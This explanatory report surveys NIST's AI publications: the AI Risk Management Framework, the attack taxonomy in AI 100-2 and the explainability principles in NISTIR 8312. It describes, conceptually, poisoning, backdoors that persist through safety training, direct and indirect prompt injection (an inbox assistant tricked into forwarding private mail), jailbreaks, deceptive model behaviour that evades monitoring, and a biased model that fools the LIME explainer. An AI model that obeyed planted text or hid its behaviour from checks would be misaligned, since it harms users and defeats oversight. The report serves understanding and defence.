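# NIST's AI reports, from the NISTIRs to the NIST AI 100 series

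## What the reports are and how NIST makes, numbers and withdraws them

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and its work now ranges from reference materials for laboratories to guidance on cybersecurity. It is not a regulator and cannot fine a company or order one to test a product. Since 2019 NIST has also published reports on artificial intelligence (AI). These reports define terms, classify types of attack, state principles or survey techniques, and following them is voluntary.

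NIST describes these reports as voluntary. A footnote in its 2025 report on attacks against machine learning, AI 100-2 E2025, disclaims any legal force. The best-known document of the family, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), is also non-binding. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) offers it as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size or sector. The OECD, a body of mostly wealthy countries that keeps a catalogue of AI policies, lists it as non-binding in *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A voluntary text can still become binding if a legislature writes it into a statute. This has happened to the AI RMF, which is one reason to care how NIST drafts, revises and retires these documents.

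On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". NIST publications from that autumn therefore use "SI systems" to refer to AI systems.

### From commission to final text

A report often starts with a request from outside NIST. Congress asked for the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Presidents have commissioned other reports through executive orders and, in 2025, through a policy document called the AI Action Plan.

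NIST then gathers material. For the AI RMF, according to NIST's resource page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2021), the agency asked the public for information in July 2021 and published a concept paper that December. It took comments on a first draft until the end of April 2022, released a second draft in August and published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. Three workshops took place during this period.

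A smaller report shows the research stage in more detail. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) studied how organisations monitor AI systems that are already in use. They first drafted categories from 23 papers. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They expanded the reading list to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted participants' comments by theme, and excerpts from the papers were sorted under the same scheme.

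Six kinds of monitoring came out of this, covering whether a system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how it affects the people who deal with it, whether it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects people at large scale. Most of the report lists obstacles, such as the lack of shared information about incidents and the difficulty of spotting deceptive behaviour in a model. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance. Rao and colleagues present the report as a record of expert views, and it is best read that way, because nobody tested a monitoring method and the people who attended a government workshop on monitoring presumably already thought that monitoring matters.

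Readers from the UK AI Security Institute and two American non-profits commented on drafts. NIST's Editorial Review Board, which must approve a text before it becomes final, approved the report on 13 February 2026, and it came out on 6 March. By then four of its eight authors had left NIST.

Many reports also go through an initial public draft, which NIST releases for comment before it approves a final text. On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a new draft on adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them) and gave readers until 18 December to respond. Two weeks after the announcement, NIST released another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

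NIST never finalizes some drafts. A document is *superseded* when NIST replaces it with a named later one, as happened with NISTIR 8269, an early draft on attacks. It is *withdrawn* when NIST no longer treats it as current, whether or not anything replaces it, as happened with NISTIR 8332, a draft on user trust.

Some reports are published but remain unfinished. *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (AI 100-3), by Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), describes how NIST built a glossary of AI terms. The work began with a database in early 2022, covered about 150 terms by May and grew to around 500 by the autumn. The team took definitions from NIST publications, international standards and scholarly literature in fields as far apart as statistics and law, and turned to journalism and websites when those sources fell short. Each term can have up to five definitions, because the team wanted to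 show how people in different fields use a word and expressly did not want to settle on one meaning.

In the glossary, 511 terms have at least one definition and 218 have at least two, so more than half have only one. The glossary is useful for looking up who has used a word and how, but it is a poor basis for a rule, which needs a single meaning. NIST released the glossary itself as a spreadsheet when it opened an online AI resource centre in March 2023, calling it a beta and promising a final version later. The last section of AI 100-3, on visualising the terms, contains only the word "Forthcoming".

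### Series, numbers and editions

NISTIR, which NIST now shortens to IR, stands for NIST Interagency or Internal Report. The series is open to any subject the agency works on. In its list of publication series, NIST says it is for interim or final reports on work for outside sponsors, and for results "of transitory or limited interest", including some it will publish more fully later. The first AI reports fitted that description well enough.

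In 2023 NIST began a dedicated series, "Trustworthy and Responsible AI", and most of the later reports carry its label, NIST AI. Its numbers run in hundreds:

- 100: reports
- 200: guides
- 300: recommendations and specifications
- 400: use cases and test packages
- 500: data management methods
- 600: profiles, which adapt the AI RMF to a particular technology or sector
- 700: evaluation reports
- 800: documents of the US AI Safety Institute, a unit inside NIST

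The numbering scheme is loose. The 100 series contains a framework, a taxonomy, a glossary, a survey of techniques and a plan for standards diplomacy. The 800 series groups documents by the unit that wrote them, regardless of type, so it includes both draft guidelines on automated testing (AI 800-2) and a literature review (AI 800-4).

An "E" followed by a year in a report's number marks the edition. AI 100-2 E2025, for example, replaced AI 100-2 E2023, which came out in January 2024 despite its number.

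| Number | Subject | Date | Status, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NISTIR 8269 | Terms for attacks on machine learning | Draft October 2019 | Superseded by AI 100-2; never final |
| NISTIR 8312 | Principles of explainable AI | Draft August 2020, final September 2021 | Final |
| NISTIR 8332 | User trust in AI | Draft March 2021 | Withdrawn; never final |
| AI 100-1 | AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Final; under revision |
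| AI 100-2 | Attacks on machine learning and defences | E2023 January 2024, E2025 March 2025 | E2025 is the latest final edition |
| AI 100-3 | Glossary of trustworthy AI | March 2023 | Published; glossary released as a beta |
| AI 100-4 | Synthetic content | Draft April 2024, final November 2024 | Final |
| AI 100-5 | Global engagement on AI standards | Draft April 2024, final July 2024 | Final text published |

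NIST's own pages can mislead readers about a report's status. The resources page that gives the AI RMF's dates labels all three NISTIRs in the table as drafts, although NISTIR 8312 became final more than three years before NIST last updated the page in February 2025.

NIST seems to have added no AI 100 number or edition in 2026. The most recent entries in its online catalogue, *Search Publications*, include AI 800-4 and some workshop summaries for that year but no AI 100 title. Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the November draft, has the title of AI 100-2 and a 2026 edition mark, but its number is Special Publication (SP) 2400-102 E2026. Special Publications are another long-standing NIST series, with subseries for particular fields. The digits 102 seem to echo 100-2, and NIST probably moved the report because of the order to stop writing "AI", which is part of the old series'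 name. The draft is in substance the next edition of AI 100-2, but anyone searching under the old number could easily miss it.

NIST has continued to publish NISTIRs since starting the AI series. On 2 November 2026 it published IR 8621, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, on what to do when an AI system is attacked or causes harm. It reports on a workshop that NIST held on 14 May in response to the AI Action Plan, which drew more than 400 participants. The report covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, and discusses how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. The NISTIR series exists for interim work like this, which NIST expects to follow by updating SP 800-61, its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, and looking at new resources for model developers.

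### The AI RMF and four degrees of uptake

The AI RMF is the document to which most of the others attach. Its first part explains how an organisation can think about AI risk and describes a trustworthy system by seven characteristics. Such a system is

1. valid and reliable,
2. safe,
3. secure and resilient,
4. accountable and transparent,
5. explainable and interpretable,
6. privacy-enhanced, and
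7. fair, with harmful bias managed.

Several of the separate reports take up one of these. AI 100-2 belongs to security and resilience, for instance, and NISTIR 8312 to explanation.

The second part, the Core, divides the work into four functions. *Govern* covers an organisation's policies and who is responsible for what, and it applies at every stage. For a particular system, an organisation will then *map* the context and its risks, *measure* those risks, and *manage* them by deciding which to treat and how. Each function is divided into categories and subcategories, which are more like a checklist. The framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

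Whether anyone uses a report is a separate question from whether it is good. Use has four degrees. The lowest is *citation*, where somebody merely refers to the report. The next is *mapping*, where somebody matches its parts to those of another framework, so that work done for one counts towards the other. NIST published mapping tables, which it calls crosswalks, on the day the AI RMF came out. The third is *adoption*, where a legislature, regulator or standards body writes the report into a rule or standard. The highest is a *measured change in practice*, meaning evidence that organisations do something differently because of the report.

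State legislatures have written the AI RMF into law. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the most recent version of AI 600-1, the AI RMF's profile for generative AI. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires whoever deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that takes account of the latest AI RMF or a comparable standard. Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI made the AI RMF one of the standards for judging whether a risk programme was reasonable, and let companies cite compliance with it as a defence. In 2025, before any of the act's duties applied, Colorado's legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026. The 2024 text is better evidence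 of which standards legislators favoured then than of companies' current obligations.

All three statutes name the AI RMF as a default but accept another recognised framework in its place, so nobody has to use it. They also refer to the latest version, so when NIST revises the framework or its profile, it changes what state law refers to without a vote by any state legislature. The revision that the White House ordered would therefore affect the Texas and Montana statutes.

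Inside the federal government, the route to adoption is less direct. According to Schlenoff's *Keynote for ANSI Innovation Summit*, NIST plans to help agencies use the AI RMF to carry out instructions from the White House budget office. The fourth degree is much harder to establish. NIST collects examples of organisations using the framework, but adopters' own accounts don't compare their practices before and after adoption, and a company can write a policy that takes account of the AI RMF without changing how it tests its systems.

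### Four administrations' worth of names in seven years

The official purpose of NIST's AI work, and the names attached to it, have changed often since the first of these reports, though only two presidents have held office in that time. In his executive order of February 2019, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Trump told NIST to plan how federal agencies should take part in developing technical standards. His aim was American leadership in AI, and he treated public trust as a condition for achieving it.

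President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, put safety, security and trustworthiness first and gave NIST a long list of tasks. The order led to AI 600-1, AI 100-4 and AI 100-5. Unlike the other reports, AI 100-5 has little to do with how AI systems behave and concerns how the United States should work with other countries and with standards bodies. NIST has since pursued the same aim more directly. In March 2026, NIST (2026) described a pilot in which it writes "zero drafts" of standards on testing and on the documentation of datasets and models, takes comments, and plans to hand the text to the private bodies that issue standards.

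The Biden administration also set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST. Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, and a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls his predecessor's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The reports that Order 14110 commissioned remained available after it was revoked. In 2026, NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still offered AI 600-1.

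In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre's March 2026 slides list its priorities as the spread of AI through the American economy, competition with China, and the secure deployment and protection of American AI. Safety is not among them, which is a change of emphasis, but according to the same slides the centre tests models for dangerous capabilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology.

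The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. More than a year later, no revised version had appeared. NIST listed the revision under future work in March 2026, and its website still described it as in progress in August. Meanwhile, NIST continued to use the existing framework as the basis for new work, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure.

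It is hard to guess how far the revision will go. Deleting a few phrases would be quick, but someone has to decide whether the instruction covers passages like those in the executive summary of version 1.0, which lists harm to the environment among the risks of AI and sustainability among the core concepts of responsible AI.

The White House then issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026) that the order applies the existing statutory definition of AI to the term, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That includes spam filters, so the term is much broader than in ordinary technical usage, where it means a usually hypothetical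 intellect well beyond the human. The order applies to new official documents and leaves earlier ones unchanged, as well as statutes, regulations and contracts. It also directs the president's science adviser to propose a new definition for Congress to enact, so the scope may change.

NIST edited its main AI page, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. By October the National Security Agency, in a joint announcement on managing incidents, was calling NIST's centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (NSA, 2026), which NIST shortens to CAISSI. Elsewhere the change has been uneven. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found the old and new terms side by side on the websites of the State and Energy departments, and California's governor has ordered his own agencies to keep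 writing "artificial intelligence".

The new word has so far changed little in the content of the reports. NIST's *Trustworthy and responsible SI* lists the AI RMF's seven characteristics, including fairness, as those of trustworthy SI. The editing looks mechanical, since a partner institute keeps "Trustworthy AI" in its name but in the next sentence aims to transform "the practice of SI".

The change in terminology is more likely to cause problems outside NIST. Wiley Rein warns that federal terms may come to differ from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes. The state statutes that refer to the AI RMF or its profile use names that include "artificial intelligence". If the revised framework has "super intelligence" in its title instead, a court may have to decide whether it is still the latest version of the document those legislatures meant.

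## Classifying attacks on machine learning: NISTIR 8269 and AI 100-2

NIST has returned to attacks on machine learning more often than to any other subject in this family of reports. Its drafts and editions on the subject all deal with attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data. NIST leaves ordinary cyberattacks, such as breaking into the server on which a model runs, to older classifications. Mistakes that a model makes when nobody is attacking it are also out of scope.

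### The 2019 draft and its critics

NISTIR 8269, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), has five authors, one from NIST and four from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They searched for survey papers by keyword, read more than a dozen and pulled out the themes and terms that most authors shared. They ran no experiments and collected no incidents. Where definitions differed, they preferred recent, general and widely used ones.

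They arranged the result along three dimensions, which correspond to threats, vulnerabilities and impacts in NIST's general guide to risk assessment:

- attacks, described by their target, their technique and how much the attacker knows about the model
- defences, divided into those that protect training and those that protect a finished model
- consequences, meaning violations of integrity (the model gives wrong output), availability (users cannot get usable output) or confidentiality (information leaks)

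The third dimension, consequences, was new. Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of the attack, under the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues separated the two because the outcome also depends on the defences in place and may not be what the attacker wanted. Suppose someone sends a model thousands of queries to copy it. The copy may be useless while the traffic slows the service for everyone else, so an attack on confidentiality damages availability.

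The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the draft relied too heavily on academic work. In SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, three of its researchers argued that a system is secure only relative to a security policy, which states what needs protecting. They imagined a model that counts people in video and sometimes misses anyone in a winter hat. At a door with badge access, this is a security problem because an intruder in a hat could slip in behind an employee. In a shop that counts customers in a queue, the same error only makes the count less accurate. Even a hat designed to fool the camera would not make this a security problem, because the shop's policy covers customers' identities but not the accuracy of the count.

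SEI also objected that most of the definitions assumed supervised classification, where a model learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. For instance, the draft defined poisoning as a way of causing misclassification, which leaves out attacks on systems that group unlabelled data. The draft also had no label for tampering with the data that operators use to check a running model, which could make a failing model appear to work.

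### Three editions later

Comments on the NISTIR 8269 draft closed on 16 December 2019, and a year later NIST was still reviewing them. In March 2023 it withdrew the draft in favour of a new one by Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST. No later edition lists any of the 2019 authors. Hyrum Anderson and Alie Fordyce, both now at Cisco, joined for the final text of E2023, which NIST approved on 2 January 2024. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of its American counterpart joined for E2025, which came out on 24 March 2025.

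NIST described two main changes in E2025: a restructured section on generative AI and an index of attacks. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) also lists agents, supply-chain attacks and benchmark datasets as new material. NIST (2025) also said it would update the report annually, but the next draft took about twenty months.

Later editions met some of SEI's objections, though its comments may not have been the reason. In E2025, Hamin and colleagues define poisoning as interference with a model during training, whatever the model does. They define ensemble learning as combining the predictions of several models, close to the wording SEI proposed. They also describe incidents outside the laboratory.

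NIST did less to address the operational complaint. The E2025 glossary has no entry for security policy, and the index has none for tampering with the data that operators use to check a model. SEI had also asked NIST to align its terms with NIST's own cybersecurity glossary, but NIST moved away from cybersecurity usage on one central term. In 2019 privacy was a subclass of confidentiality, the usual word in cybersecurity, whereas in E2025 "privacy" is the top-level term and covers even the theft of a model's parameters. Hamin and colleagues defend this as the custom among researchers in the field.

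### How E2025 sorts attacks

The five axes of E2025 are:

- the type of system, which is either predictive AI (it classifies or forecasts) or generative AI (it produces new content)
- the stage of the life cycle at which the attack happens, either training or deployment
- the attacker's goals
- the attacker's capabilities
- the attacker's knowledge

An attacker's goal may be to violate a system's availability, integrity or privacy. Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, *misuse enablement*, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. Capabilities are what an attacker can control, such as part of the training data, the model itself or the documents it processes. The attacker's knowledge ranges from everything about the system, in *white-box* attacks, to little or nothing, in *black-box* attacks, where they can perhaps only send queries. White-box attacks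 are less realistic, but researchers study them to test a defence against the worst case.

The 2019 draft separated an attack's consequences from the attacker's intent, and E2025 in effect recombines them. E2025 has no separate axis for what actually happened, and it discusses defences under each attack rather than as their own dimension. This arrangement is convenient for someone designing a defence, but less so for someone investigating an incident, who can usually see the damage but may have to guess the attacker's goal.

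In an *evasion attack*, the attacker changes an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. The altered input is an *adversarial example*. In its standard form, for a model *f*, an original input *x* and a wrong answer *t* that the attacker wants, it is *x* + δ, where δ solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, so the formula describes the smallest change that produces the chosen answer. In the untargeted version, the change can produce any wrong answer.

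NIST's definition in words has become looser than the formula. In 2019 the change had to be "small but intentionally worst-case", a phrase that SEI criticised. The E2025 glossary requires only a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior", which also covers cruder tricks. Hamin and colleagues count as evasion the case of a New Jersey man who, according to prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. They also cite a study of a commercial phishing page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than solving an optimisation problem. These cases seem to justify SEI's worry that academic papers give a skewed picture of real attacks.

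*Poisoning attacks* happen during training. The attacker tampers with training data (data poisoning) or with the model and its parameters (model poisoning). Some attackers want to make the model useless, and others want to change its answers in a few chosen cases. A *backdoor* makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing may not reveal it.

*Privacy attacks* extract information from a system. An attacker may reconstruct training data, infer a general property of the dataset, or work out whether one person's record was in it, which is sensitive if the dataset comes from a study of patients with a rare disease. Privacy attacks also include model extraction, which targets the model's design or parameters.

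A *supply-chain attack* targets a system through a third-party component, such as a dataset or a pre-trained model. Developers of generative AI often build on other companies' models, and a backdoor in such a model can persist through later training, including safety training.

*Prompt injection* is possible because a language model receives its instructions and data through the same channel. An application's designer writes instructions for the model, and the attacker supplies text that overrides them. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page, email or document that the model will read for a user, who is often the victim. A *jailbreak* is an attack by a user who wants output the model is supposed to refuse.

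### Two attacks in both schemes

If a spam filter keeps learning from incoming mail, attackers can send it messages meant to skew its training so that a few fraudulent emails later get through. Attackers tried something similar on Gmail, sending millions of messages to poison its filter.

An AI assistant that summarises a user's inbox could read a stranger's email, treat text in it as an instruction, and forward private messages to the stranger. Hamin and colleagues report that researchers have identified this kind of attack.

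| | Poisoned spam filter | Hijacked email assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019: technique | Training attack, indirect poisoning | No matching entry |
| 2019: consequence | Integrity violation, targeted misclassification | Privacy violation |
| 2025: system and stage | Predictive, training | Generative, deployment |
| 2025: goal | Integrity | Privacy |
| 2025: capability | Control of training data | Control of a resource the model reads |
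| 2025: knowledge | Black-box | Black-box |
| 2025: identifier | NISTAML.024, targeted poisoning | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection, and NISTAML.039, compromising connected resources |

The attack on the spam filter fits both schemes. The attack on the assistant does not fit the 2019 scheme in NISTIR 8269, which recognises two techniques against a finished model. In evasion, the attacker perturbs a clean example to make a classifier err, which nobody did here. In what Tabassi and colleagues call an oracle attack, the attacker queries the model and studies its answers, and the stranger did neither. The scheme does cover the harm, since its privacy violations include leaks of personal information from a model's legitimate inputs, but it has no way to show that the attacker acted through material the victim asked the model to read.

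The older scheme has one advantage in that it records an attack's outcome. If a filter had blocked the outgoing messages, an investigator using the 2019 dimensions would record a working defence and no privacy violation. Under the E2025 axes, the entry would be the same whether or not anything leaked.

### Identifiers and the problem of counting

The E2025 index gives each kind of attack an identifier beginning with NISTAML. According to Vassilev, this lets people refer to attacks precisely and should help companies build products that check compliance. Some attacks appear more than once, so the 23 attack identifiers fill 36 places in the index. For example, prompt injection (NISTAML.018) appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, and indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) under the first three.

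An attack can also have more than one number. Model poisoning is .011 when it threatens availability, .026 when it threatens integrity and .051 when it comes through the supply chain. These categories overlap because four of the index's five top-level classes are defined by the attacker's goal and the fifth, supply-chain attacks, by the route. A supplier who sells a model with a backdoor, for example, is also attacking its integrity. The body of the report uses two more numbers, .016 and .017, for attacks on availability, but the index omits them.

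This affects incident counts. If the email assistant leaks messages and also gives its user a false summary, that single incident belongs under both privacy and integrity, and adding up the classes would count it twice. A total for model poisoning will be too low if it covers only one of the three numbers. The safest method is to give each incident its own record and attach every NISTAML number that applies. The shares for each class may then add up to more than 100%.

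NISTAML numbers also do not identify particular flaws. Two unrelated attacks on different products can share a number, so it cannot be used to tell whether two reports concern the same weakness. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses a thought experiment to explore how vulnerability management might adapt if individual flaws in machine learning received identifiers.

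On 3 June 2025 NIST added a note to the report's web page about an error on page x, where the index begins. It put the correction on a list of potential updates for a future revision rather than changing the report immediately. For anyone building software on the index, that list is worth checking before copying the numbers.

### What defences can and cannot do

Hamin and colleagues are pessimistic about defences. Modern cryptography often rests on proofs that a method is secure under stated conditions, but widely used machine-learning algorithms have no such proofs. Most defences are used because they seem to work, and many have failed against attackers who knew how they worked. One group of researchers got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another defeated 13 published defences.

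Three defenses against evasion have held up better. *Adversarial training* adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data, which takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs. *Randomized smoothing* uses the answer the model is most likely to give when random noise is added to the input. It can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, but only for some inputs. *Formal verification* proves properties of the model mathematically, but it takes a lot of computation and is hard to apply to large models.

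The strongest tool for privacy is *differential privacy*, which adds randomness so that the output depends very little on any one person's record. In the standard definition, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a chosen parameter. This factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1. The 2020 US census used ε = 19.61, which gives a factor of roughly 330 million, so the formal guarantee alone promises very little protection. The actual protection may be much better because the mathematics often describes a worst case, so E2025 also recommends measuring leakage with test attacks. Differential privacy does not protect the model itself from extraction.

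Some of the limits are theoretical. E2025 cites a result that if a model has any chance of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. But the result does not show how to find that prompt or how long the search will take. Hamin and colleagues acknowledge this, arguing that testing before release can still make an attack require more resources than most attackers will commit. Their more practical advice on prompt injection is to assume that an attacker can turn the model against its user, and to limit the data and tools the model can reach.

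Defending a model against attacks can conflict with other goals. A model trained only for accuracy tends to be less robust and less fair, and one trained for robustness may lose accuracy and treat groups less equally. Explainability can also conflict with robustness, and privacy with fairness. E2025 suggests comparing systems on a *Pareto front*, the set of designs where improving one property would make another worse. This rules out designs that are worse on every count but doesn't settle which design on the front to use, a decision E2025 leaves to each organisation. In his slides, Vassilev calls it impossible to maximise all these properties at once, while the report he co-wrote says only that it "may not be possible".

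### Agents

E2025 has only two paragraphs on the security of agents, systems in which a model repeatedly chooses actions and uses tools such as a web browser. E2025 explains that an agent inherits the weaknesses of its model, and that prompt injection becomes more dangerous when the model can run code or send data elsewhere. This explanation is still sound, and the hijacked email assistant is a simple example of it. E2025 also describes research on agents as at an early stage.

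E2025's treatment of agents dated quickly. In spring 2025, Vassilev was already showing diagrams of systems with several agents. He warned about third-party AI components in them and pointed to CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues published that year. He also said that NIST was working on threats to agents with OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. In a system with several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input. E2025 arguably covers this, since it mentions malicious emails that make an assistant send more of them, but it has no class for attacks that spread between agents.

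The index has a larger gap because the report is about attacks. It leaves out the damage an agent can do without an attacker. NIST's workshop report on incident management, IR 8621, also covers such cases. An organisation that recorded only incidents with a NISTAML number would miss them.

### Who refers to the taxonomy

The evidence that E2025 has been adopted is mostly citations. The OECD's policy catalogue has listed it since May 2026, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) include it among the agency's work on AI and cybersecurity. Neither shows that anyone has matched the NISTAML numbers to another framework or written them into a rule.

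Vassilev's slides are evidence of collaboration with OWASP, but not of OWASP adopting NIST's categories. Hamin and colleagues take several of their examples from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so in that case NIST is citing MITRE rather than the reverse.

The withdrawn 2019 draft, NISTIR 8269, also remains in circulation. The British AI Standards Hub describes it in an entry titled *A taxonomy and terminology of adversarial machine learning*. NIST's project page *Artificial Intelligence* also describes the draft, and recommended it to organisations even after its withdrawal. Readers who start with either page get a classification that has no category for prompt injection.

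## Explanation and user trust: NISTIR 8312 and the withdrawn NISTIR 8332

Before revising its 2019 draft on attacks, NIST started two reports about the people who use AI systems or are affected by their decisions. It finished NISTIR 8312, which is about what makes a good explanation of a system's output. NISTIR 8332, which NIST withdrew, was an attempt to model why people trust one system and not another.

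### Four principles and a refused loan

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define an explanation broadly, as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. They propose four principles for any system that is meant to be explainable:

- *Explanation*: the system "delivers or contains accompanying evidence or reason(s) for outputs and/or processes".
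- *Meaningful*: its explanations are "understandable to the intended consumer(s)".
- *Explanation accuracy*: an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output", or "accurately reflects the system's process", or both.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system runs only "under conditions for which it was designed", and only if it is confident enough in its answer.

NIST introduced the draft with the example of a loan application, and a hypothetical refusal shows how a system can meet some of the principles and fail others. Suppose a bank's system turns down an applicant and gives the reason that her debts are too high for her income. Giving a reason satisfies the first principle, and because she understands it, the second is satisfied too. But if the system refused her because of her postcode, the explanation is inaccurate. If the bank instead sent her the model's several thousand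 numerical weights, the explanation would be accurate, and the engineer who maintains the model might understand it, but she would not. And if all her income comes from abroad, while the developers designed the system for people with domestic salaries, the system should not have made a decision at all.

None of the principles requires the decision to be right. An accurate explanation of a bad decision is still useful, because a rejected loan applicant, for example, can use it to appeal. US credit law already requires lenders to notify people of refusals. In *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*, Burt and Hall (2020), of the AI legal and technical advisory firm bnh.ai, argued that appeals are a fundamental reason to want explainable AI and that the draft had treated them too briefly.

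Making an explanation more accurate often makes it harder to understand. Google (2020) argued that an explanation true to all 175 billion weights of the language model GPT-3 would be incomprehensible. Phillips and colleagues accept that a short explanation may leave a lot out, as when a tornado alert gets people to act quickly without explaining why forecasters issued it.

It is harder to say how much an explanation can omit before it misleads. Patel (2020) imagined a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian to avoid crashing into another car. The only explanation in the car's record is that it swerved left to avoid a collision between cars. In Patel's view, this explanation satisfies all four principles even though it omits the pedestrian.

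### From the draft to the final text

NIST released the draft on 18 August 2020. NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists 54 submissions. NIST also held a workshop with three panels in January 2021, described in its *Explainable AI Workshop Summary* (2021). Phillips and colleagues thank the commenters as a group without linking anyone to a particular change, so such links can only be inferred by comparing the texts.

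The draft's first principle, as quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* (2020), called for evidence or reasons "for all outputs". Google objected that people may not care why an app recommended a film they don't want to watch. It added that a general account of a system can be more useful than a reason for each output, and suggested model cards, which are short summaries of a model's design, limits and proper uses. ITI (2020), a trade association of technology companies, also objected to the apparent premise that every AI system must be explainable. In the final text, an explanation can cover a system's process instead of its outputs, a model card counts as an explanation, and some systems may not need one. These changes make the principles more realistic but also easier to avoid, since a company can decide that its system needs no explanation.

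The draft of the fourth principle allowed a system to operate under the conditions it was designed for *or* when it was confident enough. The final text changed one word to require both. Phillips and colleagues describe a bird-identification system that is given a picture of an apple. Read literally, the draft would have allowed the system to call the apple a robin as long as it was confident.

The definition of an output changed too. The draft defined it as the result of a query, which doesn't suit a self-driving car. Both the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Comments to NIST on Explainable AI Principles* (2021) and the comments by Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, raised this problem. The final definition includes actions, and one of its examples is navigating an automated vehicle.

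The draft also sorted explanations into five categories, which Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020) summarised:

- user benefit, such as telling an applicant why a lender refused a loan
- societal acceptance, to make the public more comfortable with a system
- regulatory and compliance, for audits
- system development, for debugging and improvement
- owner benefit, as when a film service explains its recommendations

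Burt and Hall pointed out that these are goals rather than types of explanation. They asked which category SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to an output, would belong in, since it could serve all five. The final text drops the categories and describes explanations by *purpose*, meaning why someone wants one, and *style*, which covers the level of detail, the format and how much a person can ask follow-up questions. The abstract still mentions "five categories of explanation", apparently a leftover from the draft.

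The final wording follows a comment most closely where it describes the views of Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. According to the draft, she considered deep neural networks inherently black boxes, unfit for high-stakes decisions. Rudin (2020) replied that this was "absolutely NOT" what her papers said and supplied a correction, which part of the final text follows almost word for word. The text now reports her argument that nobody should assume accuracy requires giving up interpretability.

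Her broader complaint was that NIST assumed developers would build an opaque model and explain it afterwards. She wanted them to start with a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. In the final text, NIST reports both this view and the opposing one without endorsing either.

This dispute matters because explanations made afterwards are approximations. A popular tool called LIME queries a model on many slight variations of one input and fits a simpler model to the outputs. Rudin warned that such an approximation may depend on features that the original model doesn't use. Her example was COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model, found that the approximation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so in Rudin's view the accusation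 didn't follow from the linear model.

A developer can also exploit the gap. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which a biased model treats real cases differently from the artificial variations that LIME generates, so LIME gives a misleading account of how the model treats real people.

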